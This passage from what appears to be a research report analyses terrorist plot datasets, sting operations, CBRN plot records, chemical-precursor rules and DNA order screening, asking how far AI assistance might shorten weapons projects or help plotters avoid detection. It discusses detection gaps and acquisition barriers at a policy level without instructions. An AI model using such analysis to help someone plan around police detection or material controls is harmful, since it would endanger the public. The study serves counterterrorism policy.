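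Kaplan used the estimate to calculate the average number of plots in progress at any time, multiplying the rate at which plots begin by their average length. About three plots began each year and lasted roughly three quarters of a year on average, which gives 2.3 in progress, or 2.6 after allowing for the five plots without start dates. If AI halved the length of plots but the same number began each year, the authorities would have only about 1.3 to find at any moment.

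Kaplan's figure of 270 days measures the time until an attack or an arrest, whichever came first. Four in five plots ended in arrest, and those plotters might have needed much longer to attack, so the figure should not be read as the time needed to prepare an attack. If arrests and attacks both happened at constant rates, and every arrested plotter would otherwise have attacked eventually, an average plot would have needed 1,350 days without interference. Both assumptions are doubtful, so 1,350 days is not an estimate of the true figure, but the calculation shows how much arrests can shorten the measured time.

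Police can also make a plot last longer, as they did in the Fort Dix case. By Kaplan's dates, that plot lasted between 269 and 489 days. The shop employee called the police in the month of the earliest possible start date, so the authorities knew about the group for almost the whole time.

The type of weapon doesn't explain the differences in plot length very well. By Kaplan's dates, the plot behind the 2009 shooting at the Fort Hood army base lasted between 97 and 339 days, though it required no bomb-making. The attempted car bombing of Times Square in 2010 took between 65 and 151 days, even though it involved building a bomb, which did not work. Much of a plot's length may come from hesitation, waiting or searching for a target, none of which a technical assistant would shorten.

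Kaplan also excluded plots that fizzled out, which may include many of the hardest weapons projects. His study is good evidence that the authorities usually had months to find a plot, but it cannot show how many of those months were spent on the weapon, or how many AI could save.

### Bombs, firearms, blades and vehicles

Comparing plots by weapon tests the claim about complex weapons more directly. In *European Islamist Plots and Attacks Since 2014*, Simcox (2017) counted 142 reported plots in 15 European countries between January 2014 and May 2017. Of these, 41 caused deaths or injuries.

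| Weapon | Plots | Plots with casualties | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explosives | 40 | 6 (15%) | 189 |
| Firearms | 32 | 12 (38%) | 158 |
| Blades | 35 | 19 (54%) | about 3, where used alone |
| Vehicles | 6 | 6 (100%) | 109 |

The death counts for different weapons overlap because some attackers used more than one kind. The 130 deaths in the November 2015 Paris attacks, for example, are counted under both explosives and firearms.

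Simcox attributes the low figure for explosives partly to detection, since buying bomb materials may alert the authorities, and partly to the expertise needed to build a bomb. He does not say how many of the 34 explosives plots without casualties ended in an arrest and how many failed because the plotters could not build a working bomb.

The percentages still allow a rough test of how much detection explains the difference between knives and bombs. A plot causes casualties only if nobody stops it and the weapon then hurts someone. If a knife attack that nobody stops almost always hurts someone, about 54% of the knife plots went unstopped. If the same share of bomb plots went unstopped, only 28% of the bombs would have worked, because 15% of bomb plots caused casualties and 15% is 28% of 54%. If half of the bombs would have worked, about 30% of the bomb plots went unstopped, and if all of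 them would have worked, only 15% did. Detection therefore explains between none of the difference, if 28% of the bombs would have worked, and all of it, if every bomb would have.

In the records of why plots ended, detection appears more often than technical failure. Outsiders thwarted 128 of Dahl's unsuccessful plots, while 15 failed during an attempt, and six of START's plots failed without anyone intervening. But some of the plots stopped by arrests might have failed later for technical reasons, because when police seize a half-built bomb, nobody finds out whether it would have exploded. Dahl names three well-known recent plots that failed at the last stage: the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, the Times Square car bomb, and the explosive packages of October 2010. All three involved explosives, so technical failure does matter among the bombs that reach their targets.

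In 30 of the plots in Simcox's data, at least one person had received terrorist training or fought abroad. Five of these plots (17%) caused casualties, compared with 35 of the other 112 (31%). This suggests that lack of skill was not the main obstacle, although the comparison isn't clean because the trained plotters more often wanted bombs and guns. Travel to Syria or contact with a terrorist group may have brought them to the attention of the authorities. The five plots by trained people that did cause casualties were far deadlier than the rest and account for more than half of all the deaths.

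American data show a similar difference between weapons. START found more foiled bombings and more successful armed assaults. Gruenewald and colleagues found that bombs were the chosen weapon in 67% of unsuccessful plots but 8% of deadly attacks, again excluding the Beltway killings. They suggest that unsuccessful plotters may have lacked the skill or resources to carry out their plans, or that changes in policing after 2001 drew in people who could never have carried out an attack. Informants took part in more than 64% of the unsuccessful plots and federal undercover agents in 42%. If an informant offers a plotter a fake bomb, the plot is recorded as a bomb plot, even though the plotter might never have obtained a bomb by himself.

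The 100% success rate for vehicle attacks is limited evidence because it is based on only six cases, and a plan to drive into a crowd may leave no trace until the driver acts. Simcox's four weapon categories cover at most 113 of the 142 plots. In the rest, the plotters intended to use something else or the weapon is unknown. If the police stopped many plots before anyone had chosen a knife or a car, the success rates for those weapons are too high.

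Together, these figures make it likely that detection explains a substantial part of the difference between bombs and simpler weapons, but they are too crude to show whether it explains most of it. If bombs mostly fail for technical reasons, good technical advice from AI could raise the 15% considerably even if the police caught just as many plotters. If plots mostly end in arrest, the same advice would help plotters much less unless it also reduced the purchases, tests or contacts they needed. In either case, even a small increase could mean many more deaths, because the six explosives plots that caused casualties killed an average of more than 30 people each.

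### Recent figures from Europe and Britain

Official counts are more recent but less detailed than the research datasets. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) gives 45 attacks and plots for 2025, reported by ten member states.

| Type of terrorism | Completed | Foiled | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jihadist | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| Right-wing | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Left-wing and anarchist | 11 | 0 | 1 |
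| Other or unspecified | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 20 | 3 |

The authorities foiled 44% of the total, but that average combines very different kinds of attack. They foiled 63% of the jihadist plots and none of the left-wing and anarchist ones, which mostly targeted buildings or vehicles and hurt nobody. eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025* lists 34 completed, 19 foiled and five failed attacks for 2024. The foiled share rose from 33% to 44% in a year almost entirely because there were fewer completed attacks, as the authorities stopped only one more plot than in 2024.

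Stabbings were the most common method in 2025, with 15 cases, followed by 11 bombings, seven arson attacks and five shootings. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with blades. Europol doesn't say how many of the bombings were completed, so its figures can't be used to update Simcox's comparison.

In one of its cases, from September 2025, two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives for an attack on a prominent public figure, and the authorities detected them because of their internet searches on how to do it. The learning that exposed them is also the part of the plot that a chatbot can most easily speed up.

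MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, occasionally publishes counts of the "late-stage" attack plots that it and the police have disrupted. techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024) puts the total since 2017 at 43 as of October 2024. A year later, the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* reported a figure of 19 since the start of 2020, given by the agency's head, Ken McCallum. At least 24 of the 43 must therefore date from 2017 to 2019, or about eight a year, compared with just over three a year since then.

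The fall may mean that there were fewer serious plots, or that MI5 stepped in earlier. McCallum also mentioned many hundreds of interventions in "developing threats", which do not count as late-stage plots. The totals also leave out successful attacks. RUSI's *The Evolving Terror Threat to the UK*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, noted that three attacks took place between July 2021 and November 2022, while MI5 disrupted eight late-stage plots. According to Counter Terror Business' *MI5 director general gives annual threat update*, MI5 now mostly investigates individuals and small groups, whereas it used to investigate larger networks.

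Many of the suspects are very young. EU member states arrested 486 people for terrorist offences in 2025, and Europol lists 130 of them as aged 18 or younger. The youngest was 12. Euronews (2025) reported that almost a third of suspects in 2024 were between 12 and 20, but the age ranges differ, so we can't tell whether the share has risen. In Britain, one in five of the 232 terrorism arrests in a year were of people under 17, according to The Independent's *MI5 faces 'new era' tackling terrorism and rise in state threats* (2025). In October 2026 McCallum said that MI5 had recently investigated a 13-year-old right-wing extremist. Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* quotes him saying that the case helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack.

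Most of these arrests have little to do with building weapons. Of the 347 people arrested for jihadist offences in the EU in 2025, police suspected 53 of preparing an attack and 11 of committing one. They suspected many of the others of spreading propaganda or belonging to a terrorist organisation. Europol does not give these offences by age, but one of its examples is a 16-year-old in Italy who had knives and axes at home and ran a messaging channel that encouraged violence against Jewish people and foreigners. A teenager who announces his views online is easier to find than an adult who quietly buys materials. A rise in such arrests could therefore make the authorities look more effective even if they were no more likely to find a long weapons project.

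## Stings, undetected plots and attacks never attempted

Arrests of boastful teenagers are one reason counts of foiled plots can mislead, but there are bigger reasons. Informants helped to build many of the plots counted, and these stings can make the authorities look better at stopping weapons projects than they are. The counts also miss plots that nobody found. Some people may have been too afraid of arrest to start a difficult project at all, but the counts don't reflect this deterrence because it leaves no arrests.

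### Plots that informants carried forward

In *60 Terrorist Plots Since 9/11*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, describes 53 of 60 Islamist plots (88%) as thwarted long before the public was in danger. In *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012), Mueller and Mark Stewart, an Australian specialist in infrastructure risk, asked how serious such plots were and sorted 50 American cases since September 2001 into four types.

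| Type of case | Number |
| --- | --- |
| A conspiracy or connection that might have grown into a plot | 3 |
| A plot that the authorities disrupted | 16 |
| A plot that the authorities essentially created or did much to advance | 24 |
| An attack or attempted attack | 7 |

Excluding the three cases that never became plots, the authorities stopped 40 of 47, or 85%. Also excluding the 24 stings, they stopped 16 of 23, or 70%. The 70% figure may be too low, because the sting category is broad. It includes the Fort Dix plot, whose members had filmed themselves firing weapons before any informant joined them.

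*An Exaggerated Threat* (2012), by the political scientist Risa Brooks in Cato Unbound, covers only the 18 plots that reached some operational readiness between September 2001 and December 2010. In 12 of them, an informant or undercover agent was present before the plotters had identified targets or looked for weapons. Those 12 plots provide little evidence of how often work on a secret weapon exposes the people doing it, because the authorities were already involved before any such work began.

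Mueller and Stewart also argue that most of the suspects could not have carried out a serious attack. The case studies they drew on describe nearly all the suspects as incompetent, amateurish or worse, and they add "gullible" for most of those caught in stings. *Chasing Ghosts* (Mueller and Stewart, 2016) calls the result "dueling delusions", in which a hothead imagines that he can change the world by blowing something up, and the authorities imagine that he might manage it.

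Critics have drawn similar conclusions from prosecution records. Dahl cites research by the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse at Syracuse University on cases against people identified as international terrorists in the five years after the 2001 attacks. About one case in five ended in a conviction, and most of those convicted received no jail time. But these figures are hard to interpret. Mueller and Stewart cite an FBI estimate that only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges, with prosecutors using simpler charges in the rest. A light sentence may mean that the suspect was harmless, or that the authorities stopped him before he had done much.

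Jesse Norris and Hanna Grol-Prokopczyk found that 317 of 580 terrorism prosecutions involved an informant or undercover agent, and that most of the 317 showed signs of entrapment, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*. The journalist Trevor Aaronson had earlier counted 158 defendants charged after FBI stings. Of these, 49, or fewer than a third, had joined plots that an FBI operative instigated, though operatives may have helped the other defendants with theirs.

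The main reply to these critics is that an early arrest leaves a suspect's ability unproven. Waiting for a working bomb is dangerous, so the plots that police stop early tend to look amateurish. Mueller and Stewart concede that a few of the suspects, left alone, could eventually have done serious if small-scale damage. Ability is also hard to judge in advance. *Terrorism, counterterrorism, and the Internet* (Mueller and Stewart, 2015) describes Jose Pimentel, a New York suspect, as hapless, but he was working from the same magazine article as the Boston Marathon bombers, who killed three people in 2013.

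The reply is a better defense of early arrests than of the counts. If nobody knows whether a suspect could have built the weapon, his arrest is weak evidence that detection stopped a project that would otherwise have succeeded.

### The Newburgh sting

In 2008 Shahed Hussain, an FBI informant, was attending a mosque in Newburgh, New York, where he posed as a wealthy Pakistani businessman. The appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Cromitie* (2013), published on FindLaw, describes the plot that followed, with dates.

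On 13 June, James Cromitie, a Walmart night worker with a record of petty drug offences, approached Hussain in the car park. By Hussain's account, Cromitie said he wanted to die a martyr and "do something to America". Hussain mentioned that military planes flew from a nearby airport. In November Hussain said he could get guns and rockets. In December he asked Cromitie to pick a target, and Cromitie suggested the airport.

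Then the plot stalled. Hussain spent two months in Pakistan, and on his return in February 2009 Cromitie told him, "I just dropped everything." The next day they photographed the airport with a camera Hussain had bought, and Cromitie later sold it to a neighbour. Hussain could not reach him for the next six weeks. On 5 April Cromitie, short of money, rang Hussain, who told him, "I can make you 250,000 dollars."

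By the end of April Cromitie had three lookouts. On 6 May Hussain drove Cromitie and two of the lookouts to a warehouse where the FBI had stored three fake bombs and two fake missiles. On 20 May Cromitie put the bombs in cars outside two synagogues in the Bronx, and agents arrested all four men. The only weapon they had obtained without the FBI was a pistol that one of the lookouts bought. Two others had tried and failed to get guns.

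This case provides almost no information about the detection hazard of a real bomb project, because the FBI's informant was present from the first day and the FBI supplied the bombs. A dataset could still record it as an eleven-month bomb and missile plot that the FBI foiled, even though only the last 45 of the 341 days between the first meeting and the arrests came after the April phone call.

The courts instead had to decide whether the FBI had entrapped Cromitie. In American law, entrapment is a defence if the government induced the crime and the defendant was not already predisposed to commit it. All three appeal judges agreed that the FBI had induced Cromitie. Two held that his own words allowed the jury to find him predisposed. The third, Chief Judge Jacobs, thought that vague wishes did not amount to a plan and that Cromitie, left alone, would have stayed angry without acting on it.

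The defendants also argued that they could never have obtained bombs or missiles. Another federal appeal court had held in 1994 that a defendant must have been in a position to commit the crime without the government's help. The majority in Cromitie's case rejected this test, reasoning that the authorities need not leave a willing man free until a real terrorist offers him real missiles. This reasoning has some force, because a man who cannot build a bomb may still be able to deliver one. But that danger depends on a skilled supplier, who would also have had to avoid detection.

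The trial judge, Colleen McMahon, later released all four men early. In *United States v. Williams*, McMahon (2023) wrote that "the real lead conspirator was the United States". In *United States v. Cromitie*, which reduced Cromitie's sentence, McMahon (2024) added that the men could not have devised the missile plot on their own. Cromitie could not arm the fake bomb even after Hussain showed him how. McMahon still called his agreement to take part heinous.

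Court results are a poor guide to capability because willingness can be enough for a conviction. *Accounting for the (Almost Complete) Failure of the Entrapment Defense* (2019) concludes that entrapment claims have nearly always failed. In *How Entrapment Still Matters*, however, Norris (2020) found that some contributed to acquittals, hung juries or lenient sentences. Aziz (2023), who compiled 646 federal cases against Muslims, objects that prosecutors use suspects' earlier social media posts to prove predisposition. Even when such posts show hatred, they are rarely evidence that someone can build a weapon.

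*Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, 2015) proposes basing the entrapment defence on how likely the defendant realistically was to offend without government prompting. A count of foiled weapons projects needs much the same test, applied to how likely each project was without that prompting.

### Plots missing from the lists

Officials sometimes claim to have stopped other plots that they cannot disclose, but Mueller and Stewart are sceptical. Dana Priest, a *Washington Post* reporter, asked intelligence officials for examples, even in general terms, and received none. Police forces usually publicise their successes. Mueller and Stewart also argue that if many able plotters were at work in secret, they would have committed more violence.

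That last question is a good argument against there being many hidden, capable terrorists, because an undetected plot that succeeds becomes a visible attack. It does not rule out that people abandoned many plots. Mueller and Stewart exclude from their own cases any plot that deterrence prevented or that the authorities disrupted too early to bring terrorism charges.

Abandoned plots occasionally come to light by accident. In a 2019 article for CTC at West Point, Simcox describes three young men in France, one of whom, Djebril Amara, began planning an attack on a military base after the *Charlie Hebdo* killings of January 2015. Amara said he had shelved the plan by March, partly because a friend was only lukewarm about it. Police arrested the men four months later, and a court jailed each for nine years. Without those arrests, the plot would probably not be on any list of plots. Simcox counts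 thwarted and abandoned plots in one category, so his totals don't show how many were abandoned.

Missing plots can distort the figures considerably. If another 60 plots had collapsed unnoticed during the period START studied, the share foiled would fall from 82% to about 55%, and the share that succeeded at least partly would fall from 21% to 14%. Detection would then account for a smaller share of the failures, and plotting would look harder than the lists suggest. Good technical advice from AI would be most likely to rescue projects that collapse because nobody can make the weapon work.

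Even plots that the press has reported can be hard to find. After Simcox published his article, other researchers told him of several cases in Belgium and France that he had missed.

### Counting plots instead of attacks

Many statistical studies count only attacks, not plots. To test whether this matters, Hegghammer and Ketchley examined how closely the numbers of plots and attacks were correlated, then applied common research designs to jihadism in Europe, using first attacks and then plots as the outcome. The results could differ, so a factor that appears to explain terrorism by one measure may not do so by the other.

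Suppose a country joins a foreign war, and the number of plots against it rises from four a year to ten. The police respond by stopping 80% of plots instead of 50%. There are two attacks a year both before and during the war, so a study of attacks would find that the war had no effect.

Hegghammer and Ketchley found that adjusting for the strength of each state's security services, in effect comparing countries that are equally good at stopping plots, did not solve the problem. Such an adjustment can fail because the chance of stopping a plot depends on the kind of plot, which a single national figure cannot capture. At the casualty rates in Simcox's earlier European data, about five in ten knife plots would hurt people, compared with one or two in ten bomb plots. If plotters switched from knives to bombs, attacks would fall even if the police and the number of plots stayed the same.

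Hegghammer and Ketchley recommend using plot data where they exist, despite their limitations. A fall in bombings could mean that fewer people are trying to build bombs or that the police are catching more of those who try, and a count of attacks doesn't show which. Plot data can help, but they still leave out anyone who decided that a bomb was too risky and never started.

### Quick attacks with simple weapons

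Mueller and Stewart argue that, given the huge increase in policing after the 2001 attacks, any sensible terrorist would want to act as quickly as possible, before being detected. If plotters reason this way, heavier policing should push them towards weapons that need little preparation.

Some terrorist groups seem to have encouraged simple methods. In 2010 *Inspire*, an English-language magazine from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, published the article that Pimentel and the Boston bombers used, which explained how to make a crude bomb at home. A plotter who can follow such instructions does not have to visit a training camp, where he might attract attention. But the instructions would also suit untrained readers who did not fear the police, so it is unclear from the article whether its editors wanted to help plotters avoid detection or to make up for their lack of training.

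Simcox's 2019 article offers a more direct test. It covers 25 European plots, from January 2014 to June 2019, by people who had tried and failed to join terrorists abroad, mostly in Syria. In 13 of the plots, at least one member was in contact with Islamic State. Eight of the 25 led to deaths or injuries, and nine involved only a knife or another edged weapon.

Some of these people acted very fast. Moussa Coulibaly stabbed three soldiers in Nice five days after the authorities stopped him in Turkey. Of the 26 people whose dates Simcox could establish, seven carried out their attack or had their plot thwarted within three months of their first failed journey, and 14 within a year. These figures measure the time since the journey, so they do not show how long anyone spent preparing. Hakim Marnissi's plot was not quick, even though he chose a simple weapon. He acquired knives to attack soldiers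 at a French naval base, and police arrested him nine months after France banned him from leaving the country.

Not all blocked travellers settled for simple weapons. At least five of the plots involved explosives, and German authorities accused one man of producing the poison ricin within about nine months of his failed attempts to reach Syria. Knives were the only weapon in 36% of the plots, compared with blades in 25% of all European plots in Simcox's earlier data. That difference is too small to show that being blocked made people choose cruder weapons, given that there are only 25 cases and some overlap between the lists.

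Most blocked travellers may never have planned an attack. Belgium prevented 99 people from reaching Syria, and Simcox's corrected article mentions two known plots by such people in Belgium. Fear of the police may have restrained some of the others, but many may have wanted only to live in the caliphate or fight in Syria, with no wish to attack anyone at home.

### Fear of discovery or lack of skill

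People may also choose simple weapons because they don't know how to make anything else. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Situation | If fear of discovery matters most | If lack of skill matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled people know that police are watching them | They choose simple weapons | They still try complex ones |
| Instructions improve but policing stays the same | Little changes | More people try complex weapons |
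| Sellers report more buyers but materials stay available | Fewer people try complex weapons | Little changes |

The existing evidence gives some support to the view that a lack of skill limits plotters. In Simcox's earlier data, plotters with terrorist training more often wanted to use bombs and guns, even though their travel and contacts may have made them easier to find. The deadliest attack by a blocked traveller was a truck attack that killed five people in Stockholm in 2017. The driver had not been too frightened to build a bomb as well, but he built it too poorly for it to explode properly.

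Mueller and Stewart's 2015 article also emphasises skill. It cites research which found that online bomb manuals contained many errors and were no substitute for practice with an instructor. Yet small groups in the United States carried out dozens of bombings a year in the 1970s, before the internet. Either those bombers were more capable than recent plotters, or bombing has since become harder for other reasons, perhaps because of tighter policing or restrictions on chemicals. Restrictions complicate the comparison because they can make a material both harder to get and riskier to ask for.

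Better data could separate these explanations. Researchers could compare trained and untrained plotters in the same country, before and after a change in policing. They could study rules that require sellers to report suspicious purchases, since these rules raise the risk of discovery but leave the materials on sale. They could also search seized messages and interviews for the reasons plotters gave for rejecting a weapon. Many plotters would never have written those reasons down, but one who discussed his plans with a chatbot may have left a dated record of what he considered, what he could not understand and whether he worried about getting caught.

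## Chemical, biological and radiological plots and controls on materials

Most plots in the general lists involved knives, guns or fairly simple bombs. START keeps separate records of plots with CBRN materials, where more of the plotters had to obtain or make something unusual. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the first of these databases, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. Its successor runs to 2024 and contains 308 failed or abandoned plots and 283 attacks, according to *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction*, START's summary of a talk by Markus Binder.

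Just over half of the recorded events therefore never became attacks. To judge how many of these the authorities prevented, we need to know what START counted as an event and why each plot stopped.

### What counts as an event

START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* covers only people with an ideological motive, so it leaves out ordinary poisoners. It lists attacks, failed attempts to use an agent, plots and "proto-plots". *From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) describes a proto-plot as an event that might prepare the ground for a plot, although the sources give no evidence of an actual plot. Its examples are the discovery of a chemical weapons manual and a group's hiring of a scientist with relevant skills.

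The next level up, "plot/pursuit" in *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014), is also broad. It ranges from a group merely discussing seeking an agent to failed attempts to acquire one. "Possession" means that the group got the agent but did not use it, and "attack" means that it did. POICN counts an attempted suicide bombing of chemical tanks at an Israeli port in 2004 as one event, and a private inquiry to a Bulgarian businessman in 2001 about buying spent nuclear fuel as another. Including so much early talk lowers the share of events that became attacks, and makes CBRN projects look more likely to fail than a list of serious attempts would.

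START also graded its sources, because reports of CBRN plots are often wrong. Researchers coded each source for competence, which reflects its record on the subject and region, and for objectivity. They then set aside the sources that failed either test and graded the event by what remained:

- The lowest level of credibility is for events with a single source, or with several that all rely on the same original material.
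- The middle level needs two independent sources that do not share a bias.
- The highest level needs three independent sources, or two with competing biases.

Just over half of the events reached the highest level of evidence. The rest are probably mostly plots, because attacks leave victims and witnesses, whereas a plot may be known only from one official's statement. The total has also changed with checking. In 2016 Breiger and colleagues reported 534 cases for 1990 to 2015, more than the 517 that START later published for a longer period, so researchers must have dropped or merged some.

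In *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, Tin, Cheng, Shin and colleagues (2023) point out two other limits of the newer database. It may over-represent countries with established news media, and it records the agent that plotters intended to use, which may differ from the one they got. Tin and colleagues warn that a ban based on these records could target the wrong substance.

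### Which projects became attacks

*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events in the newer database, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. In its summary of Binder's talk, START calls almost the same number "successful", but the 284 include attempts that harmed nobody. Only 65 of them are known to have killed anyone with the CBRN agent itself.

| Material | Events | Attacks or attempts | Share that became attacks |
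| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | 456 | 237 | 52% |
| Biological, including toxins | 132 | 28 | 21% |
| Radiological | 57 | 5 to 10 | 9% to 18% |

The events overlap because some plotters explored more than one material. The radiological row has a range because Binder's wording doesn't make clear whether his percentage refers to attacks or all events. Another 3% of events involved attempts to acquire nuclear material.

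As with knives and bombs, the harder weapon is used less often, and this pattern has the same weakness as evidence about detection. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, say chemical weapons are popular because some need less specialised equipment, and describe many technical obstacles to biological ones. Lack of skill could therefore explain much of the table, even if police detection played no part.

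Ackerman and colleagues counted 88 events in the United States between 1990 and 2013: 47 attacks, six cases of possession without an attack, and 35 plots or failed attempts at acquisition. Of the 41 projects that did not become attacks, 35 (85%) ended before anyone had the agent, and 47 of the 53 groups or individuals who obtained it went on to use it. Acquisition looks like the main barrier, and few people seem to have been stopped after it. But the figures would probably miss someone who obtained a poison and then decided to discard it. The 35 also include people who only talked and may never have tried to buy anything.

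By 2024 the American total had risen by 37 events to 125, but only two of the added events were attacks, which brought the number of attacks to 49. Some of the additions are older cases that START found later, which suggests that the number of known failures depends heavily on how long researchers look. The figures therefore do not show that American policing improved.

Location makes a large difference too.

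| Country | Events | Attacks or attempts | Share that became attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambodia | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| Iraq | 52 | 42 | 81% |
| Afghanistan | 25 | 19 | 76% |
| Japan | 40 | 27 | 68% |
| United States | 125 | 49 | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 9 at most | 29% at most |
| Russia | 50 | 13 | 26% |

Binder found that at least 122 of the 284 attacks took place amid an active insurgency, where armed groups tend to have more resources and a more stable place to work. Japan's figure mostly reflects one cult, Aum Shinrikyo. The shares in Britain and the United States may be low because ordinary policing stopped many projects. They could also be low because British and American reporters and courts recorded failed plots that nobody would have noticed in wartime Iraq. Russia doesn't fit either explanation well, since it had an insurgency in Chechnya and has few open records.

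Breiger and colleagues found a similar effect of place when they analysed 175 of the best-documented events. Religious extremists were less likely than others to get as far as possessing an agent overall, but more likely to do so in a group of South Asian cases. A typical case in that group was a 2008 attack in Kandahar, in which men on motorcycles sprayed acid at schoolgirls. The researchers speculated that weak monitoring by the authorities had given these extremists more freedom.

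### Failed, abandoned or interdicted

Police stopped some of the 308 plots that did not become attacks. In others, the plotters lost interest, ran out of money or failed to make a viable weapon, an outcome that POICN codes separately. Only the plots that police stopped are direct evidence that the authorities detected a project in time.

Binder identifies 32 plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned. The remaining 276 or so cannot all be credited to the police, because it is often unclear why a plot ended and abandonment is easy to miss. Even if the police had stopped every one, interdiction would account for 47% of the events in the database. Excluding the 122 attacks in insurgencies raises this maximum to 59%. Both figures are well below the 82% of jihadist plots in the United States that START recorded as foiled, though START's list includes many stings.

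Some plotters who abandon a CBRN weapon go on to plan a conventional attack, as happened in 12 of the 32 cases. An Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan in 2017, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an airliner, and had returned to a chemical weapon when the authorities stopped it. Binder suspects that other successful bombers and gunmen may have considered a CBRN weapon first, without anyone finding out. He adds that a government might sometimes do better not to make plotters abandon a CBRN project if the project is likely to fail and the alternative is a bomb that works.

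AI could shorten some weapons projects but lengthen others by helping plotters continue work they would now abandon for lack of skill. The authorities would have more time to find these longer projects.

The number of plots that stopped short of an attack rose fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005, fell sharply, then rose again between 2008 and 2012 and between 2015 and 2020. Binder thinks these waves follow periods of stronger enforcement. The last wave, of 36 abandoned or interdicted plots, also followed the rise and fall of Islamic State's own chemical attacks by a year or two. An increase in failed plots can therefore reflect stronger enforcement, more plotters or both.

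### How the authorities found CBRN plots

*CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* (McCann, 2021) uses POICN to study interdictions around the world, which researchers had neglected in favour of attacks. The study is exploratory and relies on simple counts and cross-tabulations. Successful interdictions often came from surveillance or from probable-cause searches, which police may make when they already have good reason to expect evidence of a crime, but the sources often did not reveal what led to them. McCann also found great variation in how plotters acquired their materials, in their motives, and in whether countries had worked together.

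The label "probable-cause search" describes the last step before the arrest but not what gave the police cause to search. That might have been a chemical supplier, a relative or an intercepted message. In his 2024 talk, Binder said that many of these searches probably followed tips from surveillance, especially American electronic surveillance, which officials had kept out of the public record. If he is right, the published figures considerably understate the role of surveillance.

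Binder also noted that a high proportion of plots came to light through chance encounters with the police, and few through informants, undercover agents or stings. The pattern is very different for conventional plots. In Dahl's list, informants, undercover agents and public tips helped to stop far more domestic plots than chance encounters did.

One explanation is that people who work on poisons are more solitary, so fewer acquaintances can report them. Another is that informants can more easily steer a suspect towards a fake bomb than a fake toxin. The difference affects how much AI could reduce the risk of detection. If most CBRN projects are mainly at risk of chance discovery, halving the time a plotter keeps incriminating material would roughly halve his risk. If secret surveillance finds most of them, a shorter project would help him less once officers were watching. The public record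 does not yet show which is the case.

Crimes without a political motive are another hint that quiet plotters are harder to find. START's trial database of such cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023, has 71 events, of which 48 (68%) were attacks or attempts. Individuals carried out 87% of them. A poisoner with a private grudge has no political cause to publicize or comrades to recruit. The comparison is rough, because START added several notable older cases, and a poisoning that injures people is more likely to make the news than one that was only planned.

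### Turning a purchase into a warning

A control on a material can deny it to a buyer, alert the authorities that someone tried to get it, or both. A shop that turns away a suspicious customer without reporting him delays him but does not make the police more likely to find him.

The European Union's rules on explosives precursors, the chemicals that can go into homemade bombs, aim both to restrict access and to detect suspicious buyers. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars the public from buying certain chemicals above a set strength, except under licence in countries that choose to issue licences. Sellers must check that a business customer for these chemicals has a trade that explains the purchase. For a longer list, which includes weaker products that anyone may buy, sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions to a national contact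 point within 24 hours. They must also report suspicious attempts to buy, so a refused sale should still produce a warning. Businesses must report significant losses and thefts as well.

Each part of this system affects a different term in the detection models. A licence creates a record before any purchase, and a background check may reveal a known suspect. A customer check adds a person who can ask questions. A duty to report makes an odd purchase more likely to lead to an investigation, even when the seller would rather avoid trouble.

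The EU regulation concerns explosives. Britain's Poisons Act 1972, as amended, covers poisons as well as explosives precursors. It includes a licensing system for the public and a duty to report suspicious transactions. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to control listed warfare agents and their main ingredients. The United States relies more on voluntary reporting by shops. Its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required businesses that held dangerous chemicals to secure them and to check staff against terrorist watchlists, but Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023.

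Radioactive material has an additional safeguard because detectors at ports and borders can sense it. Ackerman and Jacome also credit police and intelligence agencies with skilful stings against people offering nuclear material for sale. They report close to 400 incidents between 1990 and 2010 in which high-threat radioactive material fell out of regulatory control, and an increase after that. But they report only one terrorist incident involving a radiological agent between 2012 and 2018, when their article was published. Most of the lost material evidently did not reach anyone who wanted to make a weapon from it.

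### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can use software to compare a requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee examines who the customer is and why they want it, and can refuse the order or contact the authorities. Screening can therefore expose a purchase that would look ordinary to a courier.

Many large companies have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but the law has lagged behind. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, a deadline they missed. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed making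 screening mandatory in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve before it becomes law.

START's records suggest that such screening would have caught few past plots. About half of the biological events involved toxins, which plotters have usually sought from natural sources. Every recorded biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin. The case for screening rests on what someone might attempt in future, particularly if AI gives more people the knowledge to try.

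### What covert tests found

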